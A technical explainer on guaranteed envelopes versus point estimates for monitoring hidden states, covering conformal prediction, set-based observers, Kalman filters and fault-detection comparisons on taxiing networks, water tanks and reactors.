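# Guaranteed envelopes and best point estimates for monitoring the hidden states of learned systems

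## What a monitor can say about a state it cannot see

A monitor is a program that watches a running system and raises an alarm when the system breaks a safety rule or is about to. The rule often concerns a quantity that no sensor measures directly, so the monitor has to infer it from the sensors' readings. It can then report one best value, or a range that should contain the true value. Both kinds of report are standard in statistics and control engineering. Researchers now apply them to learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. It is much harder to say how wrong an estimate can be for these systems.

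TaxiNet, a neural network that Boeing gave to outside researchers for study, uses images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate how far an aircraft is to the left or right of a taxiway's centre line, and a controller steers the aircraft using that estimate. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always stay within 1.5 m of the line. Suppose the network estimates an offset of 1.2 m. A monitor that checks only this estimate stays silent because it is within the limit. But if the network's errors on test images with known positions are nearly always below 0.5 m, the true offset could easily be between 0.7 and 1.7 m. A monitor that checks this range raises the alarm because part of it is past the limit.

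The offset here is a hidden state, a quantity that matters for safety and that the monitor must infer because it cannot observe it directly. The figure of 1.2 m is a point estimate, a single best value given with or without a spread. The range from 0.7 to 1.7 m is an envelope, a set of values that should contain the hidden state. An envelope can be an interval, a region or a one-sided bound. The 1.5 m is the alert limit, the largest error or risk that the operation can tolerate. Whether the monitor raises an alarm depends on this limit as much as on the envelope. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) checks the same network against a looser rule, that the aircraft never strays more than 8 m from the line and so never leaves the taxiway. The same envelope gives no alarm when the limit is 8 m.

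A decision of this kind was central to a real accident. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official US investigation, describes how an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact, Fortune (2019) reported, but the software first classified her as a vehicle, changed the classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's lane. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software identified her as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash, too late to brake. An envelope containing every path a car, cyclist or pedestrian could take from that spot would probably have reached into the car's lane much earlier,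 but it would also have done so for many people who were only standing at the kerb.

### Certain envelopes and probable ones

A sound envelope is guaranteed to contain the hidden state if its stated assumptions hold. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), explain the logic. An observer sees only part of what happens, so many histories of the system fit the observations. The monitor may output "true" only if a property holds in every one of those histories and "false" only if it fails in every one. Otherwise it must output "?". A sound envelope applies the same rule to numbers by keeping every value that fits both the observations and the assumptions. Set recursions update the envelope step by step as new measurements arrive. A reachable set, which contains all the states a system could get to from a given set of starting states, provides an envelope for future states.

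Some hidden states cannot be detected by any method. In one of Bollig's example systems, every observation after a fault is the same as it would have been without the fault, so the monitor's output stays at "?" forever. In another, the fault eventually becomes detectable, but the delay has no upper bound, so the alarm is certain to come but may come too late to be useful.

A calibrated envelope contains the hidden state with a stated probability, given assumptions about the data. Such envelopes are practical for learned systems because it is difficult to prove that a neural network's error never exceeds 0.5 m, but easy to count how often the error stayed below 0.5 m on test images. A point estimate with a spread, such as the output of a Kalman filter, gives a calibrated envelope only if the spread matches the real errors, and for neural networks it often doesn't. *Conformal Prediction and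 Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical classifier's confidence scores add up to one like probabilities, but that nothing in the calculation ties them to how often the classifier is right.

The hidden state in the taxiing example is a physical distance on the ground that a learned controller depends on. In work on language models, "hidden state" usually means a property of the model itself, such as whether it represents a statement as true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same tools to that property. It converts the score of a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, into a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. A single label in the set indicates confidence, several indicate doubt, and an empty set indicates that the statement is too unusual to classify.

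The same mathematics applies to the language model, but its estimates can't be checked in the same way. A surveyor can measure where the aircraft was. Researchers can look up whether a statement is true, but no independent instrument measures what the model represents as true, so they have to use the statement's truth label in the calibration data as a proxy.

### What caution costs

A miss is a dangerous case that the monitor lets through, and a false alarm is a safe case that it flags or blocks. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any part of the envelope is past the alert limit has fewer misses but more false alarms. If the envelope is sound and its assumptions hold, there are no misses, because the envelope contains the true value and so extends past the limit whenever the true value does. The drawback is conservatism, which means the extra width of the envelope or the safe actions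 that the monitor blocks because of it. With a 0.5 m margin and a 1.5 m limit, if an aircraft is 1.1 m off the line and the network estimates exactly that, the envelope reaches 1.6 m and the monitor raises a false alarm.

In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) simulate a robot that must come within 0.6 units of two targets, whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. From earlier sensor readings with known errors, they compute a bound C on the error that holds for both targets at once with 95% probability. To allow for that error, the planner must bring the robot within 0.6 − C of the measured positions. Worse sensors make C larger and leave the planner less room, and once C exceeds 0.6 no plan qualifies. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) describes a version of this for robots moving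 among people, the "robot freezing problem", in which uncertainty about where everyone else will go becomes so large that the robot comes to a deadlock.

A monitor that reports a car's speed as "between 0 and 1,000 km/h" is always right, but its envelope is too wide to be useful. Coverage, the share of cases in which an envelope contains the true value, does not reveal this problem because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, anyone can reach full coverage by outputting every possible answer. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a procedure that outputs every possible answer with probability 95% and no answer at all otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 95%, even though it does not use the data. A coverage figure is therefore close to meaningless unless the envelope's width is reported with it.

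### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from held-out examples so that errors stay below a chosen rate. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, dates from 2002. It works as follows for the taxiing network.

1. Train the network on one part of the data and hold out n further images, each with a measured true offset.
2. Give every held-out image a score that is larger the worse the network did. The plainest choice is the absolute difference between the estimated and the true offset.
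3. Choose an error rate a, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = (1 − a)(n + 1), rounded up. The k-th smallest score is the threshold q.
5. For a new image, report the estimate plus or minus q. With a different score, the envelope consists of every value whose score would be at most q.

With 99 held-out images and a = 0.05, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.5 m, an estimate of 1.2 m gives an envelope from 0.7 to 1.7 m.

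The guarantee comes from a counting argument about 100 scores: the 99 old ones and the new image's, which is still unknown. If the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, and ties can only raise that chance. The guarantee holds even for a poor network, whose large held-out errors raise the threshold and widen the envelope. Lindemann and colleagues checked the coverage for their robot's sensors by repeating the procedure 500 times at each of three calibration sizes. Against a target of 95%, they measured 96.3% with 100 calibration examples, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000.

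Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool. If calibration used only images from a clear morning, images from a wet evening are not exchangeable with them. Steering can also break exchangeability, though less obviously. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) collected taxiing images by placing a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, and kept 15% of them for calibration. A moving vehicle visits positions in an order set by its own steering, and each image closely resembles the one before, so the assumption that these images are exchangeable with the random ones needs to be justified.

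The method also needs a minimum number of held-out cases. A k-th smallest score exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires n ≥ 1/a − 1. For a = 0.05 the minimum is 19 cases, and with 19 the threshold is the largest error among them. With 18, k is still 19, so no such score exists and only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee. An error rate of one in a thousand needs 999 cases and one in a million needs 999,999, which makes very small error rates impractical wherever true values are hard to collect.

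### Average coverage and coverage for each kind of case

The 95% is an average in two respects. First, it averages over the held-out examples the designers might have drawn, so a particular monitor's coverage can be higher or lower. For independent draws and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the standard deviation of a single calibrated monitor's coverage as about √(a(1 − a)/(n + 2)). With n = 99 scores and a = 0.05, that is 2.2 percentage points, so a monitor with a true coverage of 93% would not be unusual. With 999 scores, the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points.

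Coverage is also averaged over all the cases the monitor will encounter, and more data does not help with this. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) found that the taxiing network fails when the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing away from the centre, because the camera then sees little of the runway. Suppose there are 1,000 new images, 950 from near the centre line and 50 from near the edge. If the envelope contains the true offset in 935 of the central images and 15 of the edge images, coverage is 95% overall but 30% at the edge. If only one case in twenty is dangerous, an envelope can meet a 95% target while missing the true value in every dangerous case.

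*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in practice when it audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers. In 57 of 68 combinations of patient group, forecasting model and error rate, a standard conformal method fell below its coverage target for the high-risk group, while coverage over all patients stayed on target. In one cohort, coverage was 83% for patients with severe symptoms on a clinical rating scale, against a target of 90%. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) reports the same pattern in language models, with easy prompts over-covered and hard prompts under-covered.

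The obvious fix is to set a separate threshold for each group, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores coverage within every group that the designers name in advance. Designers can also group cases by the true answer and calibrate only on known dangerous cases, which controls misses directly. But each group then needs its own 1/a − 1 examples. Zhong and colleagues had so few patients with two copies of a risk gene that the correct threshold for that group was often infinite. Since "an infinite band is useless at the bedside", they substituted the largest score available, and coverage for the group was 58% against a target of 95%. Their eventual remedy, which pools scores across rounds of training, raised coverage for patients with severe symptoms to the 90% target, with a band about twice as wide as the one calibrated on all patients. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction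 for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) describes the same trade-off on hospital records, where methods that target finer groups often return larger prediction sets.

Guarantees for ever finer groups would eventually become a guarantee for each individual case, which is unattainable in practice. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) explains that, for continuous measurements and without further assumptions, any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length. A finite sample almost never contains the exact input at hand, so it cannot rule out that the true value jumps arbitrarily at that input, and the interval has to allow for every such jump. Hullman and colleagues nonetheless found applied papers that present split conformal prediction as a "personalized" measure of uncertainty.

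### How a valid guarantee misleads

A mathematically correct guarantee can mislead if its assumptions are false, and this failure cannot be detected from the envelope alone. One sensor error larger than the assumed maximum is enough to invalidate a sound envelope. The weak point of a calibrated envelope is usually the assumption of exchangeability, which *SConU* (2025) describes as hard to verify and often violated when language models answer questions. In one of its experiments, the calibration questions came from one academic subject and the test questions from another, and the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose well above the chosen limit of 28%.

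A guarantee can also be valid but cover the wrong quantity. Boeing's requirement applied to the whole taxi run, which may involve hundreds of images, but 95% coverage per image allows the envelope to miss on about one image in twenty. Lindemann and colleagues avoided a small version of this mistake by using the larger of the two sensor errors as their score, so the guarantee covered both targets together.

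Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, measured how far the success rate over all questions can exceed the rate among the answers a user actually reads. In their system, a language model searches Wikipedia and writes an answer, and a conformal threshold then deletes claims with weak links to the retrieved passages. The guarantee is that every remaining claim has support, which an empty answer satisfies automatically. With GPT-6 Luna and a 95% target, only 17% of the questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, still had a non-empty answer after filtering. Of those answers, 89% had full support, up from 65% without the filter. Counting empty answers as successes raises the rate to roughly 98% over all questions. The calibration sets were small, with 30 questions each. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which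 tests a related system, reports rates of only 78% and 72% among non-empty answers in two settings where empty answers had raised the overall figure.

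## Water tanks and an oscillator tracked by sets and by a Kalman filter

Engineers built guaranteed envelopes long before they worried about learned systems, for machines with known equations and errors they could bound from a data sheet. Water tanks are a common test case. When a tank has no gauge, its level is a hidden state, which an engineer has to infer from the inflow, the levels in neighbouring tanks and the physics of outflow. If envelopes are too wide or too slow to compute for water tanks, we have little reason to expect better ones for a neural network.

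*A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) traces the approach to Fred Schweppe's *Recursive State Estimation* (1968) and to *Recursive State Estimation for a Set-Membership Description of Uncertainty* (1971) by Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes. The Kalman filter, the standard tool at the time, treats every error as random with a known variance and reports a best estimate with a spread. Schweppe instead assumed only that each error stays within a known limit, and computed an ellipsoid that must contain the state.

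### The two recursions

Both methods alternate between prediction, which uses the system's equations to carry the estimate forward, and correction, which updates the estimate with a new sensor reading.

1. Start with a set of states that contains the true one.
2. Push every state in the set through the equations of motion, and add every disturbance that the assumptions allow.
3. Take a reading, and find all the states that could have produced it with a sensor error inside the bounds.
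4. Keep only the states that appear in both sets, and go back to step 2.

This procedure discards only states that contradict a reading or a bound, so it never discards the true state if the bounds hold.

The Kalman filter carries two numbers for each state variable, a mean m and a variance p (with several variables, p becomes a matrix that also records how their errors vary together). Take a state that stays where it is apart from a random disturbance of variance q, and a sensor whose error has variance r. For a reading y, the filter computes:

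- predicted variance: p′ = p + q
- gain: K = p′ / (p′ + r)
- new mean: m + K(y − m)
- new variance: (1 − K)p′

The innovation, y − m, is the gap between the reading and the prediction, and the estimate moves by a fraction K of that gap. A noisy sensor makes K small, so the estimate hardly moves. If the equations are linear and the errors are normally distributed, the mean and variance exactly describe the state's probability distribution given all the readings so far.

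Most real systems are nonlinear. The extended Kalman filter replaces their equations with linear approximations around the current estimate and ignores the approximation error. A set method has to bound that error over the whole set to keep its guarantee, and much of the width and computing time described below comes from doing so.

### One state and two readings

Suppose a state starts between 0 and 2 and drifts by at most 0.1 per step, and a sensor reads it with an error of at most 0.5. To get matching variances for the Kalman filter, we treat each quantity as uniformly distributed over its range. A range of half-width h then has variance h²/3, which gives 0.333 for the initial state, 0.0033 for the drift and 0.083 for the sensor error. The sensor reads 1.8, then 0.4.

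| | Set | Kalman mean | Kalman standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [0, 2] | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| After the first drift | [−0.1, 2.1] | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| After a reading of 1.8 | [1.3, 2.1] | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| After the second drift | [1.2, 2.2] | 1.64 | 0.26 |
| After a reading of 0.4 | empty | 1.07 | 0.20 |

A reading of 1.8 is possible only if the state is between 1.3 and 2.3, and this interval overlaps the predicted set on [1.3, 2.1]. The Kalman gain at this step is 0.80, so the mean moves 80% of the way from 1.0 to 1.8. The range within two standard deviations of the new mean is 1.12 to 2.16, which includes values at both ends that the bounds rule out.

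The reading of 0.4 is consistent only with a state between −0.1 and 0.9, but the prediction puts the state between 1.2 and 2.2. These intervals don't overlap, so the set method returns an empty set, which proves that at least one assumption is false: the starting range, the drift limit, the sensor limit or the equation itself. The Kalman filter instead moves its estimate to 1.07, and its standard deviation shrinks. The standard deviation would shrink after any reading, however strange, because the formula for the variance doesn't include the reading. Someone monitoring only the estimate and its standard deviation would conclude that the state was now known more precisely.

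Engineers guard against this by comparing the innovation with its expected size, a residual test also common in aircraft navigation. The innovation here is −1.24 and its expected standard deviation is 0.39, so the reading is 3.2 standard deviations from the prediction, and a gate set at three would also flag it. An alarm from the gate means that the reading is unlikely, by a threshold the designer chose, while an empty set means that the reading is impossible under the assumed bounds. A second reading of 0.6 would also have left the set empty, but it would have passed the gate because it is only 2.7 standard deviations from the prediction.

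The proof works in one direction only, because a fault can leave the set non-empty. Suppose the true state is 1.9 but a faulty sensor reads 0.8. The set shrinks to [1.2, 1.3], which is not empty but excludes the true state. The Kalman filter does no better, with an estimate of 1.26 and a standard deviation of 0.20. A sudden narrowing of a sound envelope can therefore mean either that the readings are informative or that they nearly contradict the model.

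An empty set also does not identify which assumption failed. *Comparison of Recent Advances in Set-membership Techniques* (Silvestre, 2024) describes the usual remedy, which is to run a separate set recursion for every fault that engineers think possible. When the set for normal operation becomes empty, a fault has occurred. When only one set is still nonempty, the fault it corresponds to is the one that occurred, provided the true fault was on the list. In Silvestre's simulation, agents in a network average their values and one agent misbehaves. Recursions using constrained zonotopes, a flexible shape described below, detected the fault after 5 steps and identified the agent after 10. Interval recursions took 31 steps to detect the fault and never identified the agent. The number of recursions grows combinatorially once several faults can occur together.

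### Why the shape of the set matters

In the scalar example, every set is an interval and the arithmetic is exact. With more state variables, each reading removes another part of the set, and the exact result soon has too many faces to store. Programs therefore replace it at every step with a larger set of a simpler shape. This set still contains the true state, so the guarantee holds, but it also contains states that the system could not have reached.

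An interval set, or box, has a lower and an upper limit for each variable. Its sides are parallel to the axes, so it can't represent a relationship between variables, such as tank 2 being low when tank 1 is high. An ellipsoid, defined by a centre and a shape matrix, can represent this relationship because it can tilt. But adding two ellipsoids, or intersecting one with the states that a reading allows, produces a shape that isn't an ellipsoid.

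A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of arrows g₁, …, gᵣ, called generators. It contains every point c + ξ₁g₁ + … + ξᵣgᵣ in which each ξ is between −1 and 1. In two dimensions this is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel and equally long. Adding a disturbance only appends its generators to the list. A zonotope must be symmetric about its centre, so slicing off one corner leaves a shape that is no longer a zonotope. A constrained zonotope also requires the ξ values to satisfy linear equations, so it can represent any bounded shape with flat faces and no dents.

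The table shows which operations each shape handles without enlarging the set. The last column gives the storage Silvestre needed for a three-variable model of an aircraft's pitch after 20 steps without trimming.

| Shape | Linear motion | Adding a disturbance | Cutting with a reading | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | enlarged | exact | enlarged | 6 |
| Ellipsoid | exact | enlarged | enlarged | 12 |
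| Zonotope | exact | exact | enlarged | 332 |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact | 1,932 |

General polytopes in their usual storage format are exact too, but they needed 35,424 numbers. With constrained zonotopes, a program must also solve an optimisation problem to find the highest and lowest value of any one variable. Althoff and Rath (2021), in *Comparison of Guaranteed State Estimators for Linear Time-Invariant Systems*, give this as a reason many researchers settle for plain zonotopes.

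The enlargement compounds because each step starts from the enlarged set of the step before. Suppose a system only rotates its state by 45 degrees per step, and an observer encloses the result in an upright square each time. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright square √2 times as wide to contain it. After eight steps the system is back where it started and the true set hasn't grown, but the enclosing square is 16 times as wide. Control engineers call this the wrapping effect. It appeared in Silvestre's four-variable model of a car's suspension, where the volume of the interval set diverged. The centre of that set was still a reasonable estimate of the state, even though the set itself was useless as an envelope.

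Nonlinear equations add their own error. *Comparison of Advanced Set-Based Fault Detection Methods* (Mu, Yang and Scott, 2022) gives a small example in which the next value of x₂ is 0.9x₂ − 0.1x₁x₂, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The next value cannot be negative, because it equals x₂ times a positive number. Interval arithmetic nonetheless gives a lower limit of −0.06, because it subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first, as though x₂ could be 0 and 1 at once.

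They fix this in two ways. First, they find the new lower limit of x₂ by evaluating the equation only on the face of the box where x₂ is already at its lower limit, which gives 0. This is valid when the time step is short enough. Second, they add redundant variables. In the same example, the other equation contains +0.1x₁x₂, so the nonlinear terms cancel in the sum x₁ + x₂, and simple arithmetic can bound that sum tightly. The program then uses the limits on the sum to tighten the limits on x₁ and x₂.

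### Fourteen observers on the same problems

Researchers had mostly tested such improvements against one or two other methods, on examples they chose themselves. Holzinger and Althoff implemented 14 set-based observers in one software toolbox, CORA, and ran them on the same problems. In control engineering, an observer is a program that infers a system's state from its readings. Ten of the 14 intersect a predicted set with the readings, as in the recursion above. One instead applies a correction formula to whole sets. The other three are interval observers, which propagate lower and upper limits separately. Researchers have also applied this idea to learned dynamics.

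One test system is the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables, x₁ and x₂. The sensor reads x₁ with an error of up to 0.2, and x₂ is hidden. A parameter μ controls how nonlinear the motion is, and the tests used μ = 0.1 and μ = 5. The other system is a chain of tanks that drain into one another, with the flow through each outlet proportional to the square root of the water level. *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021* (Althoff, 2021) introduced it as a stand-in for reservoirs between hydroelectric power stations. The small version has gauges on 3 of its 6 tanks, and the large version has them on 21 of its 30. Every level starts between 16 and 24 m, and the gauges are accurate to 0.2 m and give a reading every half second.

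Holzinger and Althoff measured tightness by box size and mean width. Box size is the geometric mean of the side lengths of the smallest axis-aligned box around the set. Mean width is the set's average width in randomly chosen directions. Each run was meant to last 100 steps.

| Test | Observers that finished | Milliseconds per step | Smallest box | Smallest mean width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, μ = 0.1 | 14 of 14 | 1.6–27 | ESO-E (ellipsoid) | ESO-E (ellipsoid) |
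| Oscillator, μ = 5 | 10 of 14 | 2.3–33 | pDTDI (interval) | CZN-B (constrained zonotope) |
| 6 tanks | 12 of 14 | 2.3–95 | pDTDI (interval) | CZDC (constrained zonotope) |
| 30 tanks | 3 of 14 | 195–1,256 | pDTDI (interval) | pDTDI (interval) |

No set shape was best in every test. The ellipsoid observer had the tightest sets on the nearly linear oscillator, where the loosest observer's box was 3.4 times as large, but it failed at μ = 5. Results from earlier papers didn't always carry over. *Guaranteed methods based on constrained zonotopes for set-valued state estimation* (2019) reported that, in one example, its sets averaged 51.4% of the radius of plain zonotopes. In the new comparison, the same method beat FRad-A, a plain-zonotope observer that linearises the equations in the same way, on the nearly linear oscillator, but at μ = 5 its mean width was 5.6 times FRad-A's.

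With 30 tanks, six observers failed within 40 steps. Two of them must check every corner of a 30-dimensional box, which has 2³⁰ corners, more than a billion. Another had to solve an optimisation problem that was too large. In most of the other failures, the sets grew from step to step until they included negative water levels, for which the square root in the outflow equation is undefined, and the program stopped. The real tanks were never close to empty, but the envelopes had become too wide for the observers to compute with.

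Three observers lasted all 100 steps. VolMin-B, a zonotope observer that minimises the volume of its sets, took 1,256 milliseconds per step, more than twice the half second between readings, so it could not have kept up with real tanks. ZBKH, which represents the state as an overlap of several zonotopes, took 195 milliseconds, and pDTDI, a descendant of the face method described above, took 326. It cuts the range of each variable into slabs, five in these tests, and propagates each slab separately, which removes the need for a short time step.

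The ranking among the three depends heavily on the measure. VolMin-B's box was 4.4 times the size of pDTDI's, but its mean width was only 8% greater. A geometric mean gives a narrow side as much influence as a wide one, so pDTDI probably gained most on tanks that already had gauges and narrow limits. The hidden levels matter more for a monitor, and Althoff's earlier results on six tanks list them separately. The best observers placed the levels with gauges within about 0.2 to 0.3 m, but the level in tank 6, which has no gauge, only within 2.8 m either way. Tank 6 is the last in the chain, so its level has no effect on any reading, and the observer can only work forward from the initial uncertainty of 4 m. An overflow alarm with its limit 2 m above the estimated level would sound whatever the actual level was.

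In that earlier study, Althoff reported that three fast zonotope observers, FRad-A, FRad-B and FRad-C, took 21 to 36 milliseconds per step on 30 nonlinear tanks, with no failures. In the 2026 comparison, all three failed between steps 40 and 100. Holzinger and Althoff do not explain the difference, but they note that no single configuration suited every observer and that tuning could improve individual results, so some of the failures may reflect the settings rather than the methods. Althoff had already warned that for nonlinear systems nobody can guarantee that the sets stay small, and recommended a separate fail-safe for when they don't.

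All of these are simulations in which the experimenters chose the error bounds and gave the observers the correct values. The comparison therefore measures the drawbacks of soundness when the assumptions are true. It does not include a Kalman filter or test what happens when the assumptions are false.

### Catching faults in reactors and a sewer

Mu and colleagues simulated faults in a continuously stirred chemical reactor, a batch reactor and a sewer with three tanks, and compared five set-based detectors with two conventional ones. The set-based detectors raise an alarm when a reading falls outside the range that the predicted set allows, which is another form of the empty-set test. One conventional detector uses an extended Kalman filter and accumulates evidence that the innovations have drifted away from zero. The other uses principal component analysis (PCA) instead of a process model.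 It learns from fault-free data how the readings normally vary together and flags those outside a 95% region.

In most of the tests, each random error followed a bell curve cut off at three standard deviations, and the set-based detectors used the cut-off points as their bounds. The table gives the delay between fault and alarm. A dash means the detector was not part of that test.

| Fault | PCA | Extended Kalman filter | Tightest set method |
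|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred reactor: inlet concentration leaves its range | 0.45 min | 0.57 min | 1.47 min |
| Stirred reactor: residence time falls by 40% | 0.06 min | 0.15 min | 0.72 min |
| Batch reactor: one sensor becomes noisier | – | no clear alarm | 0.6 s |
| Batch reactor: a rate constant falls to half its minimum | – | at once | missed |
| Sewer: rain inflow leaves its range | 300 s | – | 1,800 s |
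| Sewer: the second tank leaks | 210 s | – | 2,850 s |

The set method was usually much slower to detect faults, taking about 13 times as long as PCA for the leak. The other four set-based detectors used looser sets and missed both the leak and the two faults in the stirred reactor. The batch reactor shows why a set method can miss a fault. Its rate constant could normally lie anywhere from 16 to 160, and the missed fault moved it to 8. That value is far from the average, so the Kalman filter's innovations grew immediately, but it is only slightly outside the normal range, and the resulting readings were still compatible with normal operation. The noisier sensor was the opposite case, because its errors still averaged zero and the innovations did not drift, but individual readings soon exceeded the old limit.

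In return, the set methods raised no false alarms during normal operation. The conventional detectors gave false alarms fairly often even when the stirred reactor was running normally, and PCA also raised severe ones when the reactor started slightly away from its steady state. The Kalman filter had more trouble when the reaction rate stayed constant at 40, well inside its permitted range of 10 to 50 but above the assumed average of 30. The filter treats deviations from the average as random, so they should cancel out over time. Here they all had the same sign, and the test statistic climbed until the alarm was permanent. A set method allows any rate in the range, including a constant 40.

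This advantage depends on the errors staying within their assumed bounds. When Mu and colleagues removed the cut-offs, so that each error stayed within its bounds only 99.7% of the time, the tightest set method raised false alarms in 12% of fault-free runs. A run had about 800 steps and six sources of error, so a rough calculation gives around 13 violations per run on average. This suggests that the guarantee lapsed at some point in nearly every run, but the output usually didn't show it because slack in the sets absorbed the violations.

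Recovering from a false alarm is also harder for a set recursion than for a Kalman filter. The filter continues from its current estimate, but a recursion whose set is empty needs a new set that is certain to contain the state, and at the time of the study no general method of finding one existed for nonlinear systems. Mu and colleagues conclude that until someone solves this, set-based detectors are unusable where the bounds are uncertain, which puts their practical value "in serious doubt". Holzinger and Althoff cite the same study as showing clear potential for fault detection. Both readings are fair, but the optimistic one applies only to plants with trustworthy bounds.

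### Combining sets with probabilities

The set-based recursion and the Kalman filter use similar algebra, although their guarantees differ. Christophe Combastel's zonotopic Kalman filter (2015) uses the Kalman formulas but replaces the covariance matrix with the generator matrix multiplied by its own transpose. The gain then minimises the combined size of the generators rather than the expected squared error. Orihuela proves in *Comparison of the guaranteed state estimator and the zonotopic Kalman filter* that, for linear systems, the zonotopic Kalman filter gives the same sets as an older method that intersects a zonotope with one reading at a time, provided that both minimise the same measure of size and the sensors' errors are unrelated. When the errors are related, the zonotopic Kalman filter can give tighter sets because it processes all the readings together. The older method needs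 less computation when there are many sensors.

In the scalar example, the zonotopic filter's gain after the first reading is 1.01/(1.01 + 0.25) = 0.80, and its centre is 1.64, both the same as the ordinary Kalman filter's. Its guaranteed interval is [1.02, 2.26], which is wider than the exact set of [1.3, 2.1]. After the contradictory reading of 0.4, the interval is [0.46, 1.69]. The filter doesn't intersect sets, so it can't produce an empty one, and a monitor has to check separately whether each reading was possible. Here the smallest possible reading was 0.42, so the check would reject 0.4 by a margin of 0.02. It would accept a reading of 0.5, although the exact recursion rules that out.

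This filter appears as FRad-C in the large comparison. On the mild oscillator it was the fastest of the 14 observers, at 1.6 milliseconds per step, but its box was nearly three times as large as the best one. It failed on the strongly nonlinear oscillator, while FRad-A, the observer closest to the older intersection method, did not. Orihuela's equivalence proof covers only linear systems.

Benavoli and Piga (2015), in *A probabilistic interpretation of set-membership filtering*, show that a set such as [1.3, 2.1] corresponds to the collection of all probability distributions that put no weight outside it, not just the uniform one. Similarly, knowing only that a die shows a number from 1 to 6 is not enough to conclude that the die is fair. Applying the ordinary rules for prediction and updating to every distribution in the collection gives the set recursion.

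If the alert limit in the scalar example is 2.0, the Kalman filter's estimate after the first reading gives about an 8% probability that the state exceeds it. The set allows distributions entirely below 2.0 and others entirely above it, so the probability could be anything from 0 to 1. An operator can weigh an 8% risk against the cost of shutting down a plant, but the set shows only that exceeding the limit is possible. However, the 8% figure assumes a normal distribution, and nobody has checked that assumption.

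Benavoli and Piga expect their result to allow filters that use whatever is known about each error, such as a range for the disturbance and a normal distribution for the sensor. A later filter by Combastel (2016) has similar aims and carries a zonotope for the bounded errors and a variance matrix for the random ones. Its envelope is calibrated rather than sound, because the random part has no absolute limit. Mu and colleagues point out that the filter linearises over the entire range of possible states, which can make its sets loose. They also describe a detector that gives up strict containment for smaller sets and a chosen false-alarm rate, but it must solve a difficult optimisation problem at every step.

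The ordinary set recursion can also use bounds that hold only with a known probability. If the chance that at least one bound fails during a run is at most 5%, the sets contain the true state throughout the run with probability at least 95%. But the stirred reactor test has 800 steps and six sources of error, so 4,800 bounds must hold, and each may fail with a probability of only about one in 100,000. For normally distributed errors, this means setting the bounds at 4.4 standard deviations instead of 3, which makes every error range nearly 50% wider. Four of the five set methods were already too loose to detect a fault in this test.

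## Interval observers when the dynamics are learned

Unlike the recursions in the water-tank tests, an interval observer produces a guaranteed envelope without storing or intersecting sets. It runs two ordinary estimators, one designed to stay below the hidden state and the other above it. *Interval observers for uncertain biological systems* (Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok, 2000) applied the idea to a population with three life stages and to biological water treatment. Biologists seldom know a growth rate exactly, but they can often give its lowest and highest plausible values, and the method needs only those limits. *Software sensors for highly uncertain WWTPs* (Alcaraz-González, Harmand and colleagues, 2002) tested such an observer on a real one-cubic-metre reactor that treated wastewater from a wine distillery. From a few live measurements, the observer computed intervals for quantities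 that had no sensor, including the amounts of two kinds of bacteria.

The simpler method can give slightly wider envelopes. In *Comparison of Set-membership and Interval Observer Approaches for State Estimation*, Pourasghar, Puig and Ocampo-Martinez found this on a simulated pair of tanks when they chose the observer's gain by the zonotopic Kalman method.

### Keeping the two estimates on either side of the state

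Suppose a state x changes at the rate Ax + b, where A is a known matrix and b is an unknown term between the limits b_low and b_high. A sensor measures y = Cx. The upper estimate x_high follows the same equation with b_high in place of b, plus a correction L(y − Cx_high) that moves it towards the reading. The lower estimate x_low is computed the same way, using b_low.

Let e be the upper error, x_high − x. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

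e′ = Me + r, with M = A − LC and r = b_high − b.

The lower error, x − x_low, follows the same equation with r = b − b_low. In both cases r cannot be negative. The envelope contains the state as long as no component of either error becomes negative.

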